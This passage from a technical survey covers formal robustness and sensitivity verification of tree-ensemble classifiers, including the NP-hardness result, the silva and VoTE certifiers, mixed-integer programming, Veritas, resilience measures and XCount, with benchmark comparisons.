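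For a single tree, the distances take little time to compute because moving from a node to its child changes the bounds of only one feature. With Euclidean distance, the certifier can subtract that feature's old squared contribution and add the new one, instead of recomputing the sum over all features. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses an update of this kind for any Lp norm, so the time for a whole tree grows only with its number of nodes.

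Wang and colleagues tested their method on ensembles of 20 trees with an L1 budget. They merged the trees in two rounds of three, which leaves some imprecision, and compared their method with an exact solver. On four of five datasets, both gave the same percentage of test inputs that were misclassified or not certified. On the fifth, which contains the handwritten digits 2 and 6, their method gave 8.8% and the exact solver 8.6%. Stopping before all trees were merged therefore lost little precision on these small models.

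Another of their experiments shows how much depends on the norm. They took ensembles of 20 stumps trained to withstand L∞ perturbations and let the attacker change a single feature by any amount. For stumps, an exact check against this attacker is easy. The models either misclassified the input or could be made to do so for these shares of the test inputs:

| Dataset | Errors with one changed feature % |
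|---|---|
| Diabetes | 100.0 |
| Breast cancer | 95.6 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 26.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes | 16.4 |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 4.5 |

The check is complete, so imprecision in the certifier cannot explain these figures. The two medical datasets have few features, and a model that relies on so few can hardly withstand an arbitrary change to one of them. Training these models against small changes to all features did not protect them from a large change to one.

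## How large a tree ensemble can be certified?

silva's refinement always ends with an exact answer, but it may have to examine a very large number of leaf combinations first. If the perturbation region reaches two leaves in each of 100 trees, and no two of these leaves exclude each other, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. How many of them a certifier can skip depends on the model, the input and ε, so no single size marks the limit. Exact methods have solved every test case for one ensemble of 1,000 trees and have run out of time on some inputs for forests of 50.

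### Why the problem is hard

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input makes a tree ensemble output a positive score is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

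The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "A or not B or C". For a list of 13 clauses, the translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5.
2. Each clause becomes a tree with three tests, one per variable. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. For "A or not B or C", it is the path where A is false, B is true and C is false.
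3. The leaf at the end of that path has the score −13, and the tree's other three leaves have the score 1.

If a choice satisfies all the clauses, the ensemble's score is 13. If any clause is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. So a positive score is possible exactly when the list has a solution. A small ε does not make the worst case easier, because an attacker who starts with every feature at 0.5 can make each variable true or false with an arbitrarily small change.

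A single tree is easy by comparison, because Chen and colleagues find its exact stability radius in time proportional to the number of nodes. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, they show that the time grows at most with the smaller of

nᴷ and (2Kn)^d

For a fixed number of features, the second expression is polynomial in the size of the ensemble. For example, 100 trees with 32 leaves each contain 3,100 tests. With only two features, these tests cut the plane into at most about 2.4 million rectangles, and a certifier can check them all. The first expression gives about 10^150 leaf combinations for the same ensemble. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, however, the second expression is far larger than the first, so it no longer helps.

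NP-completeness applies to arbitrary ensembles, and trained ones may be easier to certify. Training can also be designed to produce ensembles that are easy to certify. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues train boosted models that a certifier can check in polynomial time.

### How VoTE explores the combinations

VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's certifier, refines regions in the same way as silva but in a different order. While silva splits every undecided region along one tree before turning to the next tree, VoTE splits a region along one tree, takes one of the smaller regions and settles it completely, using further trees if necessary, before moving on to the next region. A separate property checker compares the range of possible scores in each region with the requirement and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure".

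VoTE follows one chain of regions at a time, and the chain never has more regions than there are trees. According to *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, its memory use therefore grows only linearly with the number of trees. The published pseudocode for silva instead keeps all the current parts of the region in a list, which can grow exponentially.

Because the property checker is separate, users can replace it to verify other requirements. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted models with 200 trees of depth 10 to imitate an aircraft collision avoidance system, then checked ten requirements on how the system should advise the pilot. Eight took about a second per model, one took about half a minute, and one took about ten minutes, although the models were the same size.

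### silva against VoTE

Ranzato and Zanella tested silva on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with changes of one brightness step per pixel. Silva took about 29 seconds to analyze a forest of 25 trees with depth 25 on the whole test set, or 3 milliseconds per image. The forest is 96.2% accurate and 39.4% stable.

They also compared silva with VoTE, on models trained separately for each tool with the same settings. Each run could take up to seven hours. In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the comparison on another machine. They gave both tools the models from the silva experiments and a limit of 60 seconds per image. These are the times for the whole test set on one processor core in 2021, together with the 2020 times and the peak memory in 2021:

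| Model | silva 2020 (s) | VoTE 2020 (s) | silva 2021 (s) | VoTE 2021 (s) | silva memory (MB) | VoTE memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 254 | 65 |
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 20 | 11 | 51 | 21 | 4,479 | 96 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 5 | 576 | 833 | 1,680 | 1,234 | 52,745 | 67 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 4,353 | 7,704 | 6,664 | 4,101 | 51,344 | 127 |
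| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 8,289 | over 7 hours | 9,710 | 7,860 | 51,328 | 68 |
| Boosted, 50 trees, depth 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 81 | 141 |
| Boosted, 75 trees, depth 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 69 | 68 |
| Boosted, 75 trees, depth 10 | 6 | 116 | 10 | 8 | 823 | 117 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 147 | 974 | 136 | 83 | 9,591 | 155 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 9,459 | over 7 hours | 7,745 | 6,795 | 34,589 | 231 |

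In 2020, silva was faster than VoTE on every model except the forest of 25 trees with depth 10. On 100 boosted trees it was 6.6 times as fast. But the tools' robustness results differed by as much as 3.6 percentage points, on the forest of 50 trees with depth 5, where silva found 17.8% of the images robust and VoTE found 14.2%. Two exact certifiers must give the same result on the same model. Ranzato and Zanella wrote that the reasons for the differences were unclear and that finding them would require a close look at VoTE's code.

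The 2021 results suggest that separate training caused the gaps. On the six models where both tools solved every image, they reported the same number of robust images. Training a forest involves random choices, so the separately trained models of 2020 were not identical.

The ranking also changed, with VoTE at least as fast as silva on all ten models, though only 1.2 times as fast in the longest run. For the forest of 75 trees, silva needed about 51 gigabytes of memory, 755 times as much as VoTE.

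VoTE's time for 100 boosted trees fell from 974 seconds to 83, while silva's hardly changed. A different model or an improved version of VoTE may explain the drop. The two runs that exceeded seven hours may well have taken so long because only silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image on these models in 2020. In 2021, VoTE left 84 images undecided for the forest of 75 trees. At 60 seconds each, these images took about 5,040 of the 7,860 seconds, and they could have taken far longer without a limit.

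Each team found its own tool to be faster, but the second comparison is fairer because both tools had the same models, time limits and hardware. It also showed that VoTE's low memory use makes it practical to run on many cores. On 32 cores, VoTE finished the forest of 75 trees in 296 seconds instead of 7,860, using 104 megabytes. Running 32 copies of silva at 51 gigabytes each would take about 1.6 terabytes, but the computers had at most 384 gigabytes of memory.

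### What a timeout does to a percentage

When an exact certifier runs out of time on an image, it has neither proved the image stable nor found an attack. Ranzato and Zanella therefore report stability as an interval. For a forest of 50 trees with depth 25 and a limit of one second per image, they give 43.1 ± 1.5%. Within that limit, silva proved 41.6% of the images stable and 55.4% unstable, leaving 3%, or about 300 images, undecided. The true percentage of stable images lies anywhere from 41.6% to 44.6%, and the midpoint is no more likely than other values.

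A paper that counts timeouts as failures would report 41.6% for this forest, which is guaranteed. A paper that excludes them would report 41.6/97, or 42.9%, which is not guaranteed because it assumes that the images that timed out are stable as often as the rest.

With a time limit, the result also depends on the computer. For the same forest of 75 trees and the same attacker, VoTE left 95 images unsolved instead of 84 when it ran on 32 cores, probably because the cores slowed each other down.

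### Thirty trees that took seven hours

Ranzato and Zanella also tested boosted models on sensor data from an electric drive. Each input has 48 measurements scaled from 0 to 1, and the model assigns it to one of 11 classes. The attacker could change every measurement by 0.01. silva needed these times for 10,000 test inputs:

| Trees | Depth 5 (s) | Depth 6 (s) | Depth 7 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
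| 20 | 36 | 109 | 108 |
| 25 | 142 | 836 | 8,203 |
| 30 | 1,031 | 6,186 | 24,699 |

At depth 5, every five additional trees multiplied the time by four to seven. The largest model had only 30 trees but took almost seven hours, while silva had checked 100 deeper boosted trees on MNIST in two and a half minutes.

On the largest model, the slowest tenth of the inputs took 99% of the total time, averaging 24.4 seconds each. silva settled more than 99% of the inputs in less than 30 seconds each, so a 30-second limit would have left an interval less than one percentage point wide. On the model with 25 trees of depth 7, one input took almost 23 minutes.

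Forests were much quicker to check on this data. A forest of 30 trees with depth 5 took 20 seconds, compared with 1,031 seconds for the boosted model of the same size. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that this is because the boosted trees use the same test at every node of a level. If the region lies on both sides of r such tests, all on different features, it reaches 2^r leaves.

This cannot explain the contrast with MNIST, where the boosted models had the same kind of trees and were quicker to check than the forests. Stability may be part of the reason, because a certifier can often verify a clearly stable input with its first, coarse bound. The boosted models were robust on more than 90% of the MNIST images, while the largest model on the sensor data was stable on only 13.8% of the inputs.

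### Mixed-integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search for an attack as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a general-purpose solver. The three-tree example shows the idea. In its unstable version, the second tree gives +0.3 when x₁ ≤ 0.4. Let p be 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if x₂ ≤ 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The total score is then

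1.5 − 1.7p + 0.5q

It is negative only for p = 1 and q = 0, which is the failing box that silva finds by splitting. The first two trees share the variable p, so the solver never combines leaves that contradict each other.

Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Constraints link the leaves to the tests and keep tests on the same feature consistent, so that if x₁ ≤ 3 is true, x₁ ≤ 5 is too. The solver then minimises the distance to the original input, in any of the four norms from the failing-box example. Another equation can require exactly one of several features to be 1, which excludes impossible inputs such as an object with no colour.

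Kantchelian and colleagues used this method on 100 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6. They found the nearest attack on every image for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 trees with depth up to 22. They also tested a model with 1,000 trees of depth 6, whose training data included altered images. The solver was still searching after a day on six cores, so they reported the best attack it had found within an hour, which gives only an upper bound on the stability radius. The models are larger than those in the silva experiments, but they distinguish only two digits, and 100 images are a small sample.

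Some certifiers instead use solvers for logical formulas. These are also exact, but according to *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024), they tend to be much slower than mixed-integer programming.

### Bounds from cliques

Chen and colleagues tested their method, which merges only some of the trees, on a robustly trained ten-class MNIST model with 200 boosted trees. Every pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method certified 78% of the test images and took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for mixed-integer programming. However, mixed-integer programming solves a harder problem because it finds the exact robustness radius, whereas some of the 22% of images that the faster method did not certify may be robust.

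*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* criticises the method on three counts. Merging 200 trees in pairs takes at most eight rounds, but each round needs so much more computation than the last that the method often stalls after a few. The method does not prioritise the trees that matter most for the bound, so much of the merging does not improve it. It also cannot produce an attack until it has merged all the trees.

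### Veritas

The same paper presents Veritas, which builds combinations one leaf at a time and always extends the most promising combination. It ranks an unfinished combination by adding up the scores of the chosen leaves and the best score that each remaining tree can still contribute with a leaf that overlaps with all the chosen ones.

In the unstable version of the example, an attacker wants the lowest score. Veritas could proceed like this:

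1. Before it chooses any leaf, the lower bound is −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5.
2. It considers both leaves of the first tree. For x₁ ≤ 0.4, the bound is −1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.2. For x₁ > 0.4, it is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
3. It continues with x₁ ≤ 0.4, where the second tree can only give 0.3. The third tree then gives 1 or 0.5, for totals of 0.3 and −0.2.
4. The combination with −0.2 is complete, and no other bound is lower. It is therefore the true minimum, and any input in its box is an attack.

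Veritas never explores the half where x₁ > 0.4 any further. In the stable version, both bounds in step 2 are 1.5, which already proves stability.

If the search stops early, the best bound so far is still valid. To find complete combinations sooner, Veritas can multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a weight w between 0 and 1. In a search for the highest score, if all leaf scores are at least 0, the true maximum is at most 1/w times the score Veritas finds. For example, with w = 0.5 and a score of 3, the maximum lies between 3 and 6. Veritas can gradually raise w to narrow this range.

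*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* reports that Veritas finds exact solutions more often than earlier methods, gives tighter bounds in the remaining cases, and can be orders of magnitude faster. According to the published version, it does especially well under strict time limits.

### Smoothing for one-split trees

Smoothing makes certification easier by replacing the ensemble with a classifier that returns the label the ensemble gives most often to noisy copies of the input. If the noise in each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the ensemble gives a label to noisy copies with probability p above ½, the smoothed prediction stays the same for all Euclidean changes smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

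For most models, p has to be estimated from random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Trees with a single test again allow an exact calculation, because their total score can be split into one part per feature, which can't be done with deeper trees. The noise in different features is independent, so an algorithm can compute the distribution of the total score by adding one feature at a time.

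In the unstable example, the ensemble assigns the label "−" only where x₁ ≤ 0.4 and x₂ > 0.6. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), each condition holds with probability about 0.159, and both hold with probability about 0.025. The label "+" therefore has a probability of about 0.975, which certifies the smoothed ensemble within a radius of about 0.196. The certificate does not apply to the original ensemble, which is stable only up to a radius of about 0.141.

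### Several classes at once

Tools for two-class models usually handle more classes by comparing two at a time. This is exact for stability, because the predicted class only has to keep a higher score than each other class.

Devos and colleagues proved that the method fails for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular class. That class must then beat all the others on the same input. In their example, a forest of three trees gives these scores to two inputs:

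| Age | Height | Body mass index | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

Class 0 beats class 1 on the first input and class 2 on the second, but it does not win on either input or on any other, so an attacker who wants class 0 cannot succeed. In a slightly altered forest, the two comparisons can return the same two inputs even though class 0 wins on a third. Whether an attack exists therefore cannot be determined from the comparisons alone.

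Devos and colleagues posed about 136,000 such questions on seven datasets to see how often this happens. On the six real datasets, the comparisons were inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted models and 9% to 27% for forests. In these cases, every comparison had a solution, but none of the inputs found was a real attack.

Not all of these cases would lead to a wrong verdict. A tool that reports an attack whenever every comparison has a solution is wrong only if no attack exists. Such errors occurred in up to 16% of all cases for boosted models and up to 21% for forests, both on a dataset of printed letters. They are always false alarms, because a target class that cannot beat one of its rivals cannot win. The paper's introduction describes the 7% to 30% as errors in robustness checking generally, but its theorem and experiments concern only targeted attacks.

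As a remedy, Devos and colleagues extended Veritas to consider all classes together. The extended version combines the highest score the target class can still reach with the lowest scores its rivals can still get. On boosted MNIST models, this took 0.84 seconds per question on average, while the separate comparisons took almost no time. A boosted model has its own set of trees for each class, so a question about ten classes involves five times as many trees as a comparison of two. The classes of a forest share the same trees, and the joint search was sometimes faster there, taking 0.02 seconds instead of 0.21 on the letters. They kept the models small enough to avoid timeouts, so these times are a poor guide to larger ones.

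### Measurements from 2025

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) measured how verification time depends on model size and training method. They used six datasets, including credit, malware and fraud data, and solved Kantchelian's mixed-integer formulation with SCIP, an open-source solver. For each dataset, they chose ε so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classifies correctly.

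The first experiments varied ordinary forests from 5 to 125 trees and from depth 3 to 9. Certification time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the number of trees and the depth. Using a tenth of the trees made the search for a suitable ε 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

They then verified models from eight training methods, six of them designed to improve robustness. Verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On each dataset, the slowest models to verify took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees were among the fastest, and most kinds of forest took about ten times as long. This agrees with the MNIST results but not with those on the sensor data, so neither kind of ensemble is always easier to verify.

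The number and depth of trees were tuned separately for each method, so Gerlach and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from model size and how much from how each method chooses its tests. Training time did not predict verification time. The two most efficient robust training methods for forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

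## Can certificates cover attacks other than small changes to a known input?

The usual certificate covers one known input and assumes an attacker who can change every feature by at most ε. This assumption suits images better than loan applications, because an applicant may lie about being married but cannot shift every entry slightly in either direction. The bank will also use the model on people outside the test set, and a proof about one applicant does not cover another with a slightly different income.

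Some certifiers replace the ball of radius ε with a list of things the attacker can do. Others prove properties of regions that contain no test input, or of all inputs at once.

### An attacker with rules and a budget

TreeCert is a certifier for single decision trees, which Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese presented in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020). It accepts any attacker that a user can write as a program. The main example is an attacker who follows rewriting rules. Each rule names a feature and has three parts:

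- a condition, which is an interval that must contain the feature's current value
- a range, from which the attacker picks an amount to add to the feature
- a cost, which the attacker pays from a fixed budget

The attacker can apply the rules in any order, and repeat them, until the budget runs out. The perturbation region P(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can produce this way, so "stable" and "robust" keep their meaning. Unlike a ball, the region can extend in only one direction, and a large change to one feature can use up the budget for the others.

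*Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) extends the method and illustrates it with a small tree. The tree returns −1 if x₂ ≤ 10 and x₁ > 5, and +1 otherwise. The attacker has a budget of 10, and one rule lets them spend 5 of it to lower x₁ by up to 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 10.

With this rule alone, the attacker can change the label of the input (6, 8) from −1 to +1 by lowering x₁ to 5. The input (8, 8) is stable because the budget allows at most two applications of the rule, so x₁ stays at 6 or above.

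### The tree and the attacker as one program

To prove this, the certifier combines the attacker and the tree into a single program:

1. Set the amount spent, s, to 0.
2. Any number of times, including none: if s ≤ 5 and x₁ is between 0 and 10, lower x₁ by some amount from 0 to 1 and add 5 to s.
3. Run the tree on the result.

The attacker's part contains a loop, so TreeCert needs the joins and widening that SAVer and silva can do without.

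Whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of domain. For the input (8, 8), intervals record that s is between 0 and 10 and that x₁ is at most 8, but not that a lower x₁ uses more of the budget. The analysis must therefore assume that the attacker may always have budget left. It keeps lowering x₁ until the rule's condition fails, and ends with x₁ in [−1, 8]. This range includes values below 5, so the result is inconclusive.

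Convex polyhedra, which TreeCert uses, can express the link between the two quantities:

x₁ ≥ 8 − s/5

The constraint holds at the start. Each round preserves it because x₁ falls by at most 1 while s/5 rises by exactly 1. The amount spent never exceeds 10, so x₁ is at least 6 and the label stays −1.

The same argument works for every input if the constraint refers to the original value of x₁ instead of the number 8. ML-Cert, the tool from the 2022 paper, analyses the attacker once in this way and reuses the result for all test inputs. It then computes an upper bound on the error rate the attacker can force.

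The bound is sound because joins and widening only add possibilities, but it can be too high even for a single tree. Suppose a second rule raises x₂ by up to 1 at a cost of 6. From (6, 8), the attacker can lower x₁ to 4 or raise x₂ to 9, but the budget of 10 does not allow both rules. The reachable inputs form two line segments that meet at a right angle, and the smallest convex polygon around them is a triangle. The triangle contains (5, 8.4), which is over budget at a cost of 11. If a tree changes its label only where x₁ ≤ 5.5 and x₂ > 8.3, a polyhedra analysis raises a false alarm.

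Such alarms seem to be rare. Calzavara and colleagues tested ML-Cert on three public datasets and report that the bound equalled the true error rate under attack in most cases. On decision trees, ML-Cert was much faster than a competing method whose running time grows exponentially, and it finished on cases that the competitor could not handle. Precision can be measured only where the true error rate is known, so the results are weaker evidence of ML-Cert's precision on those harder cases.

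### Why an ensemble would lose precision

The 2020 experiments covered only single trees; ensembles were left to future work. The 2022 paper added logistic regression and neural networks with one hidden layer, but not ensembles.

One could write an ensemble as a program that runs the trees in turn and adds up their scores, but the analyser can lose precision when it joins the branches after each tree. Take the stable three-tree ensemble that silva certified with one split. Its first tree gives −1 if x₁ ≤ 0.4 and +2 otherwise, and its second gives +2 if x₁ ≤ 0.4 and −1 otherwise. After the first tree, the analyser joins the two branches into one polygon, which contains points where x₁ is just above 0.4 and the total is close to −1, although the true total there is 2. The second tree then subtracts 1 and the third adds at least 0.5, so the lower bound is −1.5, no better than bounding each tree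 separately.

silva avoids this loss because it never joins the parts of a region. Program analysts have a similar technique, trace partitioning, which keeps a separate description for each branch taken, and ML-Cert uses it. For an ensemble it would restore the precision, but the number of descriptions could multiply with each tree, just as silva's parts do.

### Robust on the test set but not beside it

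For any type of attack, a robustness percentage describes only the inputs in one test set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) argue that this percentage can be misleading about other inputs that could just as well have been in the set.

Their example is a tree with two features:

| | x₂ low | x₂ high |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10 | +1 if x₂ ≤ 5 | −1 if x₂ > 5 |
| x₁ > 10 | +1 if x₂ ≤ 8 | −1 if x₂ > 8 |

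Suppose the attacker can change one feature by at most 1. The input (12, 7) is stable because the attacker can raise x₂ only to 8, where the label is still +1. But the attacker can move (12, 7.2) to (12, 8.2), where the label is −1. The tree's measured robustness therefore depends on which of these inputs is in the test set, since the first counts as a success and the second as a failure. In an illustration with a slightly different attacker, the same tree is robust on 70% of one test set and 40% of another whose points lie close to those of the first.

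They propose a stricter measure called resilience. Let N(x) be the neighbourhood of x, the set of inputs that one might have drawn instead of x. In their experiments, N(x) is an L∞ ball of radius ε. A classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every input in N(x). In the example, the tree is robust but not resilient on (12, 7) for ε = 0.5.

The definition requires only stability on the neighbours because their correct labels are unknown. If the attacker can alter every feature, stability still means that the classifier gives all neighbours the same label as x. A series of small changes, each to one feature, leads from x to any neighbour. The attacker could make each of these changes, so the label stays the same throughout.

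Resilience is therefore sometimes just robustness against a stronger attacker. If the attacker can change all features by up to δ, a classifier is resilient on x exactly when it is robust on the L∞ ball of radius ε + δ. If the attacker can change only one feature, the region to check is a union of boxes, one per feature, each allowing a change of up to ε + δ in that feature and up to ε in the others. An exact certifier such as silva could therefore prove resilience to either attacker by checking one larger box or several, although Calzavara and colleagues write that traditional methods cannot readily prove resilience because N(x) contains infinitely many inputs.

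### Finding the unstable regions without any test data

Their own method has a different advantage in that it uses no test set. It searches the whole feature space for inputs whose label the attacker might change, and needs to do this only once per model.

For a single tree, the analysis passes records from the root down to the leaves. A record, which they call a symbolic attack, consists of a box of original inputs, a box of altered inputs and the cost of the alteration. For the example tree, it works like this:

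1. The root has one record, which contains all inputs, unaltered, at cost 0.
2. Inputs with x₁ ≤ 10 reach the left child unaltered. Inputs with x₁ in (10, 11] can also reach it if the attacker lowers x₁ into (9, 10], which costs 1.
3. The analysis continues to the leaves and discards every record that exceeds the budget. Here the budget is 1, so it discards attacks that change both features.
4. It then compares leaves with different labels. If some inputs reach one leaf unaltered and the other after an attack, they may be unstable.

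The result is a map of the unstable inputs:

- x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ in (4, 6]
- x₁ > 10 and x₂ in (7, 9]
- x₁ in (9, 11] and x₂ in (5, 8]

Everywhere else, the tree is certainly stable. Checking resilience then means testing whether N(x) overlaps any of these boxes.

An ensemble can change its label only if at least one tree does, so the analysis starts with the records of all the trees. For each record, it computes which labels the ensemble can give to the original inputs and which it can give to the altered ones. If both sets contain only the same single label, it discards the record. If the sets have no label in common, it keeps the record as unstable. Otherwise, it splits the record into smaller ones and repeats the check. The user can stop the process at any time, and any undecided records then count as unstable. Calzavara and colleagues call this a static analysis. Like an abstract interpreter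 for the box domain, it uses boxes, and its only possible error is to count stable inputs as unstable.

A program can also use the map to return the model's label for inputs in the stable area and "no reliable prediction" for all others. Its output then shows, for each new input, whether an attacker could still change the label.

### What the resilience experiments found

Calzavara and colleagues used three public datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker could change one feature by up to 0.03 on the diabetes data, 0.07 on Cod-RNA and 0.15 on the breast cancer data. They trained ordinary trees and forests, as well as models designed to withstand attacks.

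To see how much robustness depends on the test set, they made 100 variants of each set by replacing every input with a random neighbour. For an ordinary forest of seven trees on the breast cancer data, robustness at ε = 0.07 ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%, while accuracy ranged only from 94.1% to 95.6%. They conclude that robustness may give a false sense of security. However, judging by the figures, the test set has only about 135 inputs, so the range in robustness amounts to seven inputs. Chance alone would also shift a robustness of 93% by up to four points either way in a new test set of this size.

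The comparison of robustness with resilience is more informative. The data-independent analysis gives a lower bound on resilience. The random neighbours give an upper bound, because a model is not resilient on an input if it fails on one of the neighbours. These are some of the results, with ε = 0.05 for breast cancer and 0.01 for the other datasets:

| Dataset and model | Robustness % | Resilience, lower bound % | Resilience, upper bound % |
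|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary tree of depth 5 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| Breast cancer, robustly trained tree of depth 5 | 94.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary forest of 9 trees | 94.1 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Breast cancer, robustly trained forest of 9 trees | 95.6 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Cod-RNA, ordinary tree of depth 5 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Cod-RNA, robustly trained tree of depth 5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
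| Diabetes, ordinary forest of 9 trees | 65.6 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| Diabetes, robustly trained forest of 9 trees | 74.0 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The bounds are mostly close together, so the analysis loses little precision on these models. On the breast cancer data, the robustly trained tree is three points more robust than the ordinary tree but eight points less resilient. This may be because the training moved the thresholds just out of reach of an attacker limited to 0.15, so a slightly stronger attack still succeeds. On the other two datasets, robust training improves both measures.

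The method scales poorly with the number of trees. On the diabetes data, the analysis took less than a second for a single tree of any depth from 3 to 15. It took seconds for nine trees of depth 3 and about 16 minutes for 17 such trees, on 20 threads. Raising the attacker's budget from one feature to five increased the time much less, from about 12 to 40 seconds for 11 trees. Most of the precision came from the first 120 iterations, so stopping early still gives useful bounds.

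### Can one feature change the label?

No certifier can prove that a useful classifier is stable on every input. Unless the classifier always returns the same label, some inputs lie so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change moves them across it. A property meant to hold for all inputs must therefore be narrower than stability.

A model is sensitive to a set of features F if it gives different labels to some pair of inputs that differ only in F. The features in F may differ by any amount. If F contains a protected attribute such as sex, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment under one common definition of individual fairness.

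Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, point out that not all such pairs are equally worrying. In their example, two trees recommend television shows from three features, and a positive total score means "recommend":

| Inputs | Feature that changes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 14) and (6, 2, 17) | third | −1.1 and 0.7 |
| (6, 4, 14) and (8, 4, 14) | first | 10.1 and −9.9 |

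Both predictions in the first pair are uncertain, while those in the second are nearly certain but for opposite classes. Boosted models commonly convert the score c into a probability 1/(1 + exp(−c)), so the definition can include a margin p, with one input's probability at least 0.5 + p and the other's at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.4, the second pair still counts, but the first does not because its probabilities are about 0.25 and 0.67.

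Deciding whether changes to chosen features can change a tree ensemble's label is NP-hard, even for one feature and trees of depth 3, although a single tree is easy to check. The proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a tree, much as Kantchelian and colleagues did, and adds a new variable v and a clause that requires v to be true. If v is false, the score is always negative, so changing v can change the label exactly when the original clauses have a solution.

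Ahmad and colleagues use a constraint solver rather than abstract interpretation. They translate the trees into pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. The user can trade precision for speed. They report running times about a tenth of those of existing tools on boosted models from earlier work.

Knowing only whether a model is sensitive to a feature has limited value, because a model that uses the feature at all will usually be sensitive to it somewhere. The solver may also find a pair containing an input that never occurs. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* argues that the examples from earlier methods often lie far from the training data, and it restricts the search to inputs close to the data. This makes the examples more realistic, but a search that finds none proves nothing about inputs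 farther from the data.

### Counting the sensitive regions

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how widespread the sensitivity is. The thresholds in the trees divide each feature into intervals, and choosing one interval per feature defines a region.

A region counts as sensitive if another region has the same intervals for all features outside F, differs in the outcome of at most d tests on the features in F, and has a score that differs by more than G. In the paper's example, two features with two thresholds each give nine regions. For d = 1 and G = 80, only the two regions with scores −15 and 70 are sensitive.

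Their tool, XCount, represents scores as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram resembles a decision tree over yes-or-no questions, but identical subtrees are stored only once. A program can add or subtract two diagrams directly. One diagram for the whole ensemble often exceeds the available memory, so XCount divides the problem:

1. It picks two combinations of intervals for the features in F that differ in at most d tests.
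2. It makes two copies of the ensemble, one for each combination, and removes the branches that no input can reach any more.
3. It subtracts the copies tree by tree and adds up the differences, which gives a diagram of the gap between the two scores.
4. It finds the regions where the gap exceeds G.

The same region can turn up for several pairs, so adding the counts would overstate the total. XCount keeps a random sample of the sensitive regions, removes any that turn up again before drawing new ones, and estimates the total from the sample. The estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. Here ε is the permitted relative error and δ is the permitted risk of exceeding it.

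Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each problem concerned one feature, and the tools were limited to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact general-purpose counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate general-purpose counter | 579 |
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

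XCount solved more than twice as many problems as the next best tool but failed on just over half. It solved fewer than half of the problems when the ensemble had more than 400 different tests. On the problems that Ganak could also solve, 99% of XCount's counts were within 10% of the exact value with ε and δ both set to 0.1.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Counting sensitive regions does not quite measure this, because each region counts once regardless of its size or how many real applicants fall into it. A few sensitive regions could contain most applicants.

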